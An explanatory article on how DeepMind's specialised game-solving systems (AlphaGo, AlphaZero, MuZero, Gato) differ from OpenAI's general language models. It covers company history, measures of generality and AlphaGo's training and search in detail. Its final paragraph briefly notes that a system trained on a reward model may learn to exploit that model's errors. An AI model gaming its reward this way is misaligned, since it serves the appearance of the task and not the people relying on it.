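# Specialised game-solving systems and general language models: the DeepMind and OpenAI approaches to building AI

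## The two laboratories and their best-known systems

Google DeepMind and OpenAI are two of the leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). DeepMind began in London and has belonged to Google since 2014. It became known for specialised systems, each trained to handle one defined task or a small family of tasks. The best known are AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's strongest players at the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. OpenAI, a San Francisco company, became known for general language models, each a single trained network that takes instructions in ordinary language and attempts almost any kind of task. The best known are the GPT models behind the chatbot ChatGPT.

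DeepMind and OpenAI have both built specialised systems and general models, though DeepMind is often associated with machines that did one thing better than anybody, and OpenAI with machines that tried everything but made mistakes on tasks that need exact answers. These descriptions fit the years from about 2013 to 2022 best, but even then each laboratory did both kinds of work. In April 2019 OpenAI Five, a set of networks trained to play the video game Dota 2, beat the reigning world champions. In December 2021 DeepMind published Gopher, a language model larger than OpenAI's GPT-3. Both companies now put most of their public effort into general models.

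### From DeepMind's founding to ChatGPT

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy by the age of five and later took a doctorate in neuroscience, according to *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), a history of the company. The founders wanted to build general AI from the start, though Hassabis recalled in *Announcing Google DeepMind* (2023) that many people in 2010 thought it was decades away. The company's first projects were much narrower. Its one-page website, quoted in Engadget's *Google reportedly buying artificial intelligence startup for $400 million* (2014), described work on "general purpose learning algorithms" and listed games, e-commerce and simulations as the first places to apply them. In late 2013, DeepMind's researchers demonstrated such an algorithm with a program, later known as DQN, that learned to play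 Atari video games from the pixels on the screen.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 and did not disclose the price. AFP's *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) cited reports of between $400 million and $500 million. USI, the Swiss university where Legg earned his doctorate, added in *Google acquires artificial intelligence start-up for 500 million dollars* (2014) that Facebook had also wanted to buy the company. Cyprus Mail's *Google AI shake-up puts Greek Cypriot Hassabis in top science role* (2026) gave a figure of about $650 million. DeepMind kept its name, its London base and Hassabis as chief executive. It built its most famous specialised systems in the years that followed.

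OpenAI announced itself on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit research company, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs, Ilya Sutskever as research director and Greg Brockman as chief technology officer. Its funders committed $1 billion, of which the founders expected to spend "only a tiny fraction" in the next few years. In the founding post, OpenAI (2015), Brockman and Sutskever described the limits of specialised systems, calling the AI systems of 2015 "impressive but narrow". They wrote that people had once hoped a program able to play chess would reveal how to build human-level intelligence, but the solution to each such task turned out to be much less general than they had hoped. Chess programs succeeded by searching through a huge number of moves, a method that helped little with anything else.

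OpenAI, founded as a non-profit, set up a subsidiary in 2019 that could take investors' money, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that year. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman as chief executive, then reinstated him within days. In October 2025 the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and the original non-profit kept control of it.

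OpenAI published the first GPT model in 2018 and GPT-3 in 2020. Few people outside the field used either one. That changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022 (HISTORY.com Editors, 2025, *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*). It was offered as a free "research preview", partly to find out from users where it failed. In the launch post, OpenAI (2022) acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but wrong answers. It could also claim not to know the answer to a question, then answer correctly when the question was slightly reworded. Much of language models' reputation for inexactness dates from this generation of systems.

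### The merger of 2023

Besides DeepMind, Google had a second large AI research group at the time, Google Brain, which the engineer Jeff Dean had co-founded inside the company in 2011. On 20 April 2023 Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, merged the two into Google DeepMind, with Hassabis in charge and Dean as chief scientist. Alba and Love (2023) reported the merger as Google's latest move to keep from falling behind in AI, which is a fair reading given that ChatGPT had been released less than five months earlier.

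*Google DeepMind*, the staff memo that Pichai and Hassabis published that day, listed the two groups' achievements from the previous decade. These included DeepMind's AlphaGo and AlphaFold, as well as the transformer, a network design that Google researchers had published in 2017 and that OpenAI's GPT models use (the T stands for "transformer"). OpenAI's best-known product was therefore built partly on Google's work, and the merger put the builders of game-playing systems in the same unit as colleagues of the transformer's inventors. Pichai assigned the unit to build "general AI systems". Its first big project was a series of multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text.

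Google named those models Gemini, Latin for "twins". Dean explains the name and the idea of a single unified model in *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, thetranscriptdesk's transcript of a conversation between him and his fellow project leaders. In *Building for our AI future* (April 2024), Pichai announced a further consolidation of Google's AI teams and repeated that the company had created Google DeepMind to make "increasingly capable and general" systems.

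Google DeepMind continued its specialised work alongside its general models. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. In autumn 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini* page had a separate menu of "specialized models" next to the general ones: Veo for video, Lyria for music, Genie for interactive worlds and a version of Gemini for robots. AlphaGo appeared further down, in a list of research breakthroughs.

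### The reorganisation of 2026

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. He still runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the unit's chief technology officer, took over its daily operations and the development of Gemini as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* contains the memos that Pichai and Hassabis sent to staff. Hassabis wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks, felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time for the big picture.

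Google was also losing senior people. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors and a joint leader of Gemini, had left for OpenAI in June, and Jumper had joined Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, that same month. On the day of the reorganisation, Google announced that Dean was leaving too, to start a public benefit corporation called Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. The next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, had also missed its June launch date (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

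Accounts of why Hassabis stepped back differ. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, cites reporting that he had been handing Gemini and consumer products to Kavukcuoglu for about a year, which supports Google's account that the change was planned and voluntary. Outside observers linked the move to competition. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) quoted Dan Shipper, who runs an AI subscription business and thought that Google needed to catch up in coding, while Hassabis cared more about other research, such as world models (systems that predict how an environment will change). Google did not attribute the change to late models, and a spokesperson said that Hassabis's and Dean's departures from their posts were unconnected. Both explanations could be true, and it is unclear from the public record how much each mattered.

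The old division between specialised and general laboratories now fits poorly, as two researchers' careers show. Kavukcuoglu led the work on DQN, which plays Atari games, and WaveNet, which generates speech. He now leads work on a general model. Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold, works for a company whose main product is a general language model.

Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) announced Google's next flagship model on 30 September, and Google released it on 13 October. According to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google recommends the model for long, many-step tasks in coding, finance, law, cybersecurity and science. Ten years earlier, DeepMind would have needed a separate system for each of these fields.

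### Some basic vocabulary

Specialised systems and general language models both use neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units, usually in layers. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes a new number on to the next layer. The input to the network might be a Go position or a sentence, written as numbers, and the output might be a probability for every possible move or next piece of text.

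The weights and some similar adjustable numbers are the network's parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion of them. They start out more or less random, and training adjusts them. A computer runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. In most products the parameters stay fixed once training ends, so the model does not keep learning while people use it.

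Some tasks, such as playing Go, come without a desired output for each step, since no table lists the right move in every position. For these tasks developers use reinforcement learning. They score how well things turned out with a number called a reward, and adjust the parameters so that the actions that led to high rewards become more likely. In Go the rules supply the reward, for example 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

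A conversation has no such rules. For ChatGPT, OpenAI asked people to rank several answers to the same message and trained a second network, the reward model, to predict their rankings. These predictions then served as the reward. According to the launch post, wrong answers were hard to remove partly because this stage of training had "no source of truth" to score against. A Go program that trains on wins and losses does not have this problem.

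A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes text. It can be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and in English it averages about three quarters of a word. The model produces its answer one token at a time, and developers charge by the token. At launch, Gemini 4 Argon cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. It might consist of a thousand exam questions with known answers, scored by the share a model gets right. Because the score is an average over those particular questions, a model that scores 95% may fail at random or may fail every time on one kind of question, and the difference matters to anyone relying on it. A score can also be too high if the questions were in the training data.

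### Elo ratings

Games need another kind of measure, because a result depends on the opponent as well as the player. The usual one is the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. Each player has a number, and the difference between two players' numbers gives the score to expect when they meet. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, then

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

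A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. For equal ratings, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. If A leads by 400 points, the exponent is −1 and the expected score is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76, and a lead of 800 points gives about 0.99. The expected score includes draws, so a chess player with an expected score of 0.91 might win only 85 games in a hundred, draw 12 and lose three.

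After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant that the rating body chooses. If K is 20, a player who beats somebody rated 400 points higher gains about 18 points, while the favourite would have gained fewer than two points for winning.

The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every player on a list would not change its predictions. A rating is therefore meaningful only relative to others on the same list. A Go program rated 3,700 on one list may be as strong as one rated 5,000 on another, or even stronger. The formula also assumes that one number captures a player's strength against every opponent, so it cannot account for a generally weak opponent who knows a particular way to beat the favourite.

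## What makes a system specialised or general

The word "general" has at least three meanings in AI, and a system can be general in one sense but specialised in another.

- A learning algorithm is general if the same training procedure works on many different problems, even if each problem needs a training run of its own.
- A trained network is general if one set of parameters handles many different tasks.
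- An interface is general if people can ask for anything in ordinary language, including tasks that the developers never thought of.

DeepMind set out to find a general algorithm. According to *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), the company's founding plan was first to "solve intelligence" and then to use the result to solve everything else. OpenAI arrived at a general network with GPT-3 and a general interface with ChatGPT.

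### Four hard cases

AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, plays chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) calls its training method "general-purpose", which is fair, since the developers supplied only the rules of each game. Within 24 hours of playing against itself, AlphaZero was superhuman on average in all three games and had beaten a champion program in each. But no single network plays all three. The algorithm trained a separate network for each game, and one that has learned chess cannot play Go well, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out.

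AlphaZero uses the rules to work out which position follows each move it considers. MuZero, which DeepMind presented in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), learns to make such predictions, so the same algorithm can also learn Atari games without rules to plan with. MuZero's algorithm is more general than AlphaZero's, but its networks are just as specialised, with different parameters for each game.

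DeepMind built a much more general network, Gato, in 2022. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, trained this single network on 604 tasks. It had about 1.2 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as GPT-3. They converted words, patches of images, button presses, the forces on a robot's joints and other data into tokens, and trained a transformer to predict the next token, as in a language model. Most of the training data came from recordings of specialised agents at work. With the same parameters, Gato could caption photographs, chat, play Atari games and stack blocks with a real robot arm.

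Gato was usually weaker than the systems it learned from. On a scale where random play scores 0% and the specialised agent scores 100%, it scored above 50% on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. It reached the average human score in 23 Atari games. Reed and colleagues also trained a network of the same design and size on 51 Atari games alone, and that network beat the average human in 44 of them. In the other seven, the recorded play it learned from was also below human level. Gato roughly matched a specialised system, however, at stacking blocks of unfamiliar shapes.

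The Atari result is weak evidence that versatility itself reduces performance, because Gato used the same number of parameters for hundreds of extra tasks. Reed and colleagues kept it small so that it could control a robot in real time, and they expected a larger version to do better.

Gato also had trouble with tasks outside its training. Its context window, the amount of material it could take in at once, was too short for it to learn a new task from a demonstration, so the team had to fine-tune it, or train it further on examples of that task. After 500 demonstrations of stacking a blue block on a green one, Gato succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a network trained from scratch. For the Atari game Boxing, the earlier training did not help.

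GPT-3 needed no such retraining for many language tasks. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that it could attempt a task after reading a few examples in the prompt, with no change to its parameters. It sometimes matched or beat systems fine-tuned for the task. GPT-3 was general in the sense that matters to a user, because the trained network could do a wide range of tasks, even though OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next token.

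If 604 tasks do not make a network general, it is unclear how many would. In a commentary on Gato, the technology publisher O'Reilly asked whether it would take thousands or millions, and whether anyone could even list them. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg helped develop two formal proposals that address this problem in different ways.

### Universal intelligence

Three years before he co-founded DeepMind, Legg worked with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter on a definition of intelligence that would apply to any machine. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turn this into a formula:

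Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and chooses the next action.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
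- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The formula includes every task, so there is no need to choose a list. Infinitely many tasks cannot all have equal weight, so the term 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more. Each extra bit in an environment's description halves its weight, so a 10-bit description gives a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit description gives about one in a million.

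Specialised systems score very badly on this measure. Legg and Hutter's example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. It earns a high reward in chess but little in other environments, and chess has a tiny weight because it is complex. If chess took 500 bits to describe, perfect play would add at most 2^(−500) to the score, a decimal with 150 zeros after the point. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards and usually repeats the best one.

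The measure suits DeepMind's idea of a general algorithm, because an agent that learns from experience can collect reward in environments it has never encountered. A chess network whose parameters no longer change would score about as low as Deep Blue.

However, nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method can find the shortest program that produces a given result. This means K is not computable, as Legg and Hutter acknowledge. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to build a practical test that estimates the score.

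A deeper objection is that the weights depend on the reference machine, the idealised computer on which the programs run. A program that is short on one machine can be long on another. Legg and Hutter expected the choice of machine to matter little for highly intelligent agents, provided that the machine was simple. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, constructed a machine that gives most of the weight to an environment where an agent that departs from one particular policy, however foolish, never gets any reward again. With a suitable machine, any computable policy, including Deep Blue's, can score close to the maximum.

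Such machines are contrived, but nobody has found a natural one that everyone would have to accept, and Leike and Hutter call the measure "entirely subjective". The measure also gives too much weight to simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine almost the whole score, although almost all environments are more complex than that. Running a company or proving a theorem would barely affect it. The formula helps explain why a chess computer is not generally intelligent, but it cannot rank real products.

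### The Levels of AGI grid

Legg returned to the problem at Google DeepMind with a more practical scheme. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) scores performance and generality separately. It compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing counts only people fluent in English. The table shows where it placed some systems in 2023.

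| Level | Performance needed | Narrow systems | General systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
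| 5. Superhuman | Better than everybody | AlphaZero, AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

AlphaZero and AlphaFold were thus at the top of the narrow column and ChatGPT at the bottom of the general one. A general system's level depends on the minimum performance it achieves across most cognitive tasks, so excellent results on a few tasks do not raise it. ChatGPT was Competent at short essays and simple code, but only Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy.

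The grid has only two columns for generality, and Gato fits neither well. It could perform 604 tasks, compared with AlphaFold's one, but it could not take on whatever a user might ask. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) propose several levels of generality instead of two, and the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports their criticism of the two-way split.

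The models of late 2026 are hard to place because Morris and colleagues proposed no benchmark and left open which tasks count and what share of them a system must pass. Todd writes in *Do we already have AGI?* that a 2025 update of Morris and colleagues' paper still placed the best models at Emerging. Todd agreed that they were not yet Competent, because they struggled with projects lasting more than a couple of days and with learning from long experience.

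OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

The model's results are very uneven. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) lists scores of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, 59.3% on a set of complex professional tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which resembles real office work. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar environments that come without instructions, the model scored 62.7% with the standard test software. It scored 99.9% with an OpenAI adapter that preserves its reasoning between requests, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The level therefore also depends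 on whether the rating covers the network alone or includes the software around it.

These scores suggest that GPT-6 Astra is well above Competent in mathematics, and perhaps in most fields with clear rules and checkable answers. Whether it is Competent at most cognitive tasks is less certain. A score of 41.4% doesn't show how it ranks against people, and the median skilled office worker might do worse on the same test. Placing it on the border between Emerging and Competent seems most defensible.

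Google DeepMind has moved away from giving each system a single level. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues including Legg and Morris, proposes a profile of ten abilities, such as reasoning, memory, attention and social cognition. Each ability would be scored against a broad sample of adults with at least a secondary education, which is an easier standard than skilled adults. Burnell and colleagues consider existing benchmarks too patchy to produce these profiles, and the examples they present describe hypothetical systems.

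### Interesting, superhuman and general

The forum writer TsviBT puts the trade-off more simply, claiming that anything current AI does has at most two of three qualities: being interesting (new and useful), superhuman (better than people can do) and general (the result of understanding that applies across fields). AlphaFold's predictions are interesting and superhuman, but not general. A language model that quickly writes a poem in which every word starts with "m" is superhuman and general in a weak way, but not interesting. TsviBT also applies the claim to learning algorithms, many of which are general and produce interesting models but are still worse than people at learning across different contexts.

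Mathematical results from 2026 challenge this claim. General language models proved conjectures that had been open for decades, in some cases with proofs that a computer could check. These proofs are new, useful to mathematicians and beyond what anybody had managed before, and the same kind of model also writes letters and software. If "general" describes the network or its interface, these results have all three qualities and the claim is false.

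TsviBT's definition, however, concerns the understanding behind a result, and a proof is weaker evidence of that. 虎嗅网's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra invented its own notation to cope with unfamiliar environments but could not carry it over from one task to the next. 程 describes a stricter test, proposed by Hassabis, of whether an AI given only pre-1901 scientific knowledge would arrive at Einstein's 1905 papers. Passing would require coming up with a new theory, whereas an open conjecture already states what to prove. The two-out-of-three claim can still hold after the proofs of 2026 only if "general" means this kind of transfer between fields, which is much harder to measure than the number of tasks a model can do.

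## How a game-solving system learns and chooses its moves

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 points of a 19 × 19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Both players see the whole board and luck plays no part, so a computer could in principle find perfect play by following every sequence of moves to its end, but there are far too many sequences to follow. With about 250 legal moves per turn and 150 turns per game, the total is roughly 250^150, or 10^360. The same calculation for chess gives 35^80, or about 10^123.

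*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes two ways to reduce the number of positions a program must search. The program can examine only the most promising moves in each position, and it can stop after some moves and estimate who is winning instead of playing on to the end. Chess programs such as Deep Blue made these estimates with formulas that experts wrote by hand, for example by adding up the values of the pieces. Nobody had found a good formula for Go, so AlphaGo learned to make the estimates from examples. Its policy network gives a probability for every legal move in a position, and its value network estimates the chance of winning from that position.

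### How AlphaGo learned

DeepMind first trained the policy network to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million positions from games on an online server. This is supervised learning, or training on examples with known answers. On positions it had not seen before, the network's first choice matched the human move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system.

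Imitation rewards a network for playing like a person, even when the person plays badly. The second stage therefore used self-play. A copy of the network played more than a million games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, which kept it from learning tricks that worked only against its latest version. Training rewarded every move the network made in a won game and penalised every move in a lost one. This penalised some good moves, but bad moves led to losses more often, so the errors averaged out over many games. The resulting network beat the imitation network in more than 80% of games.

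DeepMind also tested the networks against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program at the time, which ran 100,000 simulations before each move. AlphaGo's self-play network won 85% of these games without looking ahead. The best earlier result for a network that only imitated human players was 11%, reported in an earlier paper. Sarah Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, mistakenly attributes that result to AlphaGo's own imitation network. In a separate tournament, AlphaGo's imitation network won about 55% of its games against Pachi, with Pachi running four times as many simulations. Much of the rise from 11% to 85% therefore came from better imitation, and the rest came from self-play.

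The third stage trained the value network to predict the winner from a single position. DeepMind first trained it on the human games, and it memorised them. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone but share the same result, so the network could recognise the game instead of judging the position. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then had the self-play network play 30 million games against itself and trained the value network on one position from each. The errors were then 0.226 on the training games and 0.234 on new ones, close enough to show that the value network was no longer memorising.

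### How AlphaGo searched

During a game, AlphaGo combined its networks with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that Go programs had used since the 2000s. The tree starts from the current position, and each branch is a possible move. The search runs thousands of simulations, each in four steps:

1. Starting from the current position, follow the moves that look best so far, with a bonus for moves that the search has rarely tried.
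2. On reaching the edge of the tree, add the new position and use the policy network to give each of its moves a probability.
3. Estimate who is winning there. AlphaGo averaged two estimates: the value network's output and the result of a rollout, a quick game that a much simpler policy plays to the end.
4. Add the estimate to the running average of every move on the path.

AlphaGo then played the move that the search had tried most often. Choosing the move with the highest average value would have been riskier, because a move tried only a few times can have a high average by luck.

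The search worked better with move suggestions from the imitation network than with those from the stronger self-play network. Silver and colleagues thought this was because people choose a variety of promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on the single best one. But the value network worked better when it learned from the self-play network's games.

They also removed components one at a time and rated the resulting programs on a shared Elo scale, where Crazy Stone, the strongest rival program, scored 1,929.

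| Policy network | Value network | Rollouts | Elo rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2,890 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 2,416 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 2,177 |
| No (simpler policy instead) | Yes | Yes | 2,077 |
| Yes, without search | No | No | 1,517 |

The policy network alone was weaker than Crazy Stone and 1,373 Elo points weaker than the full program. Averaging the rollout result with the value network's estimate worked best because the two made different errors. A rollout ends in a real score, but its moves are poor. The value network approximates the outcome of much better play.

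In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in formal games. It was the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap. Fan Hui won two of the five faster, informal games. In March 2016 a stronger version with larger networks won 4–1 against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

Move 37 of the second game against Lee surprised the commentators. According to Sarah Dean, AlphaGo's engineers found that the imitation network put the chance of a human player choosing it at 1 in 10,000. A program that simply copied people would almost never have played it.

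### The AlphaGo Zero loop

AlphaGo still depended on records of human play, and many problems have no comparable records. Human knowledge can also be too expensive or too unreliable to use, as Silver and Hassabis (2017) explained in *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of the next version. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and learned without any human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how the system also replaced AlphaGo's two networks with one that outputs both move probabilities and a value, and dropped the rollouts.

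AlphaGo Zero's training repeats the following loop:

1. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself, with 1,600 search simulations before each move.
2. For every position, the computer stores how often the search tried each move and who eventually won the game.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its value comes closer to the actual result.
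4. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far, and replaces it if it wins more than 55% of them.

The loop works because the network plays better with search than without it, so the search gives it better moves to imitate. Once the network has learned them, the next search starts from better suggestions and finds still better moves. The rules determine the winner of each game, which keeps the value estimates based on real results.

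At each step down the tree, the search picks the move with the highest score on this formula:

score of move a = Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

- s is the position and a is a move available in it.
- Q(s,a) is the average value of all the positions that the search has evaluated after playing a from s.
- P(s,a) is the probability that the network gave to a before the search.
- N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried a from s, also known as its visits.
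- N(s) is the total number of visits to all the moves from s.
- c is a constant that sets how much the search explores.

The first term favours moves that have done well. The second favours moves to which the network assigns a high probability, but it shrinks as the search tries them more often.

Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 visits from a position, all to moves A and B. Move A has an average value of 0.52, a probability of 0.6 and 90 visits. Move B has an average value of 0.50, a probability of 0.1 and 10 visits. The network spreads the remaining probability of 0.3 over so many other moves that none of them scores high enough to be chosen.

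A: 0.52 + 0.6 × 10/91 = 0.586

B: 0.50 + 0.1 × 10/11 = 0.591

The search examines B next, even though A has the better average and the network gives A a higher probability. If B's average stays at 0.50 after this visit, B's score falls to 0.584 and A leads again. B gets many more visits only if its results improve.

During training, a second formula measures how far the network is from its targets. This is the loss, which training tries to make as small as possible:

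loss = (z − v)² − π·log p + k‖θ‖²

- z is the result of the game for the player to move, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
- v is the network's value for the position, between −1 and 1.
- π is the list of move probabilities from the search, based on the visits to each move.
- p is the network's own list of move probabilities. To calculate π·log p, multiply each probability in π by the natural logarithm of the matching one in p, then add up the results.
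- θ stands for the network's parameters, and ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares.
- k is a small constant, 0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero.

The last term is the regularisation. It discourages large parameters, which helps to prevent the network from memorising its training games.

If the search in the example stopped after 100 visits and made each move's probability proportional to its visits, π would be 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. The network gave these moves probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, so the middle term is −(0.9 × log 0.6 + 0.1 × log 0.1), or about 0.69. This term would fall to its minimum of 0.33 if the network gave 0.9 and 0.1, so training raises the probability of A. If the network's value was 0.5 and the player went on to win, the first term is (1 − 0.5)², or 0.25. If the player lost, it is (−1 − 0.5)², or 2.25, and training lowers the value much more strongly than it would have raised it after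 a win.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, using four of Google's AI chips while the older program used 48. A larger network trained for 40 days won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, a version that had won 60 out of 60 online games against top professionals. These results show that AlphaGo Zero was superhuman on average, though people later found ways to beat strong Go programs built on the same method.

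For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught player did, but the self-taught player beat it within its own first 24 hours of training. Imitating experts is therefore a different goal from playing well, and a system trained only to imitate them may never play better than they do.

Search was still essential after 40 days of training. The finished network had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, but only 3,055 when it played its most probable move without searching. Taken literally, the Elo formula implies that the network alone would win about one in 200,000 games against the full program.

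### What AlphaZero and MuZero removed

AlphaGo Zero still relied on some features of Go. A Go position means the same thing when the board is rotated or reflected, so each position supplied eight training examples. Every game also ended in a win or a loss. Chess has neither property, because pawns move only forwards and many games are drawn. AlphaZero therefore dropped the rotations and reflections and learned to predict the expected result, with a draw counting as 0. It also dropped the 400-game test between networks and used almost the same settings for all three games, whereas AlphaGo Zero's settings had been tuned for Go.

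*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reports final tests in which the programs had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero played 1,000 games of chess against the champion program Stockfish, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. That is an expected score of 0.57, or a lead of about 52 Elo points. The gap was clear but small, partly because strong chess programs often draw. AlphaZero also won 91.2% of its shogi games against the champion program Elmo and 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero. It examined about 60,000 chess positions per second, a thousandth of Stockfish's 60 million, because its network directed the search to fewer, better moves.

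Training AlphaZero took 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. In Go, it took 30 hours to surpass the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. The preprint *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* reported 8 hours for this and claimed superhuman play within 24 hours, which does not hold for Go in the final experiments. These times don't measure the total computing involved, since DeepMind used 5,000 AI chips just to generate the games. In the preprint, chess training used 44 million games.

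AlphaZero's search used the rules of each game to find the position after a move, list the legal moves and recognise the end of the game. MuZero replaced all three uses with a learned model. One part of its network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, called the hidden state. A second part takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the next hidden state and any reward. A third gives the move probabilities and value. The hidden state does not have to represent the board accurately, because the network is trained only to predict moves, values and rewards correctly.

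MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, as *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* reports. It also beat the previous best system in 42 of 57 Atari games. Its median score across all 57 games was about 20 times that of a human tester.

In Go, the learned model was good enough that MuZero kept playing better as its searches grew to 100 times the length used in training. In Atari, longer searches helped only a little, and the gains stopped at about 100 simulations per move, perhaps because the model was less accurate. MuZero still needed the real games to learn from. It played through 20 billion frames of Atari, and in board games, a program that had the rules built in supplied the results.

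### What the recipe needs

Across these versions, DeepMind removed human games, knowledge of Go and finally the rules used in the search. Four requirements remained:

- a simulator of the task, or a model that the system can learn from experience
- a clear score that a computer can calculate
- attempts cheap enough to repeat millions of times
- a fixed set of moves to choose from at each step

Without a simulator, a system has to learn a model of the game, and the model's errors can build up as the search looks further ahead. A long search may then lead the system to choose a plan that works only in the model. The Atari results suggest a milder form of this problem, in which extra search stops helping.

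The score has to be exact, but the usual rules of Go do not always give a well-defined one. Human players often stop before they have settled every boundary, because they agree on who owns what. DeepMind therefore trained AlphaGo Zero with a stricter scoring system that a computer can always apply. With such a score, a Go program gets stronger as it plays more games. No such scoring system exists for an essay or a medical consultation. Developers can use a reward model instead, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT, but the system may then learn to exploit the reward model's errors, and more training can make it worse at the real task.

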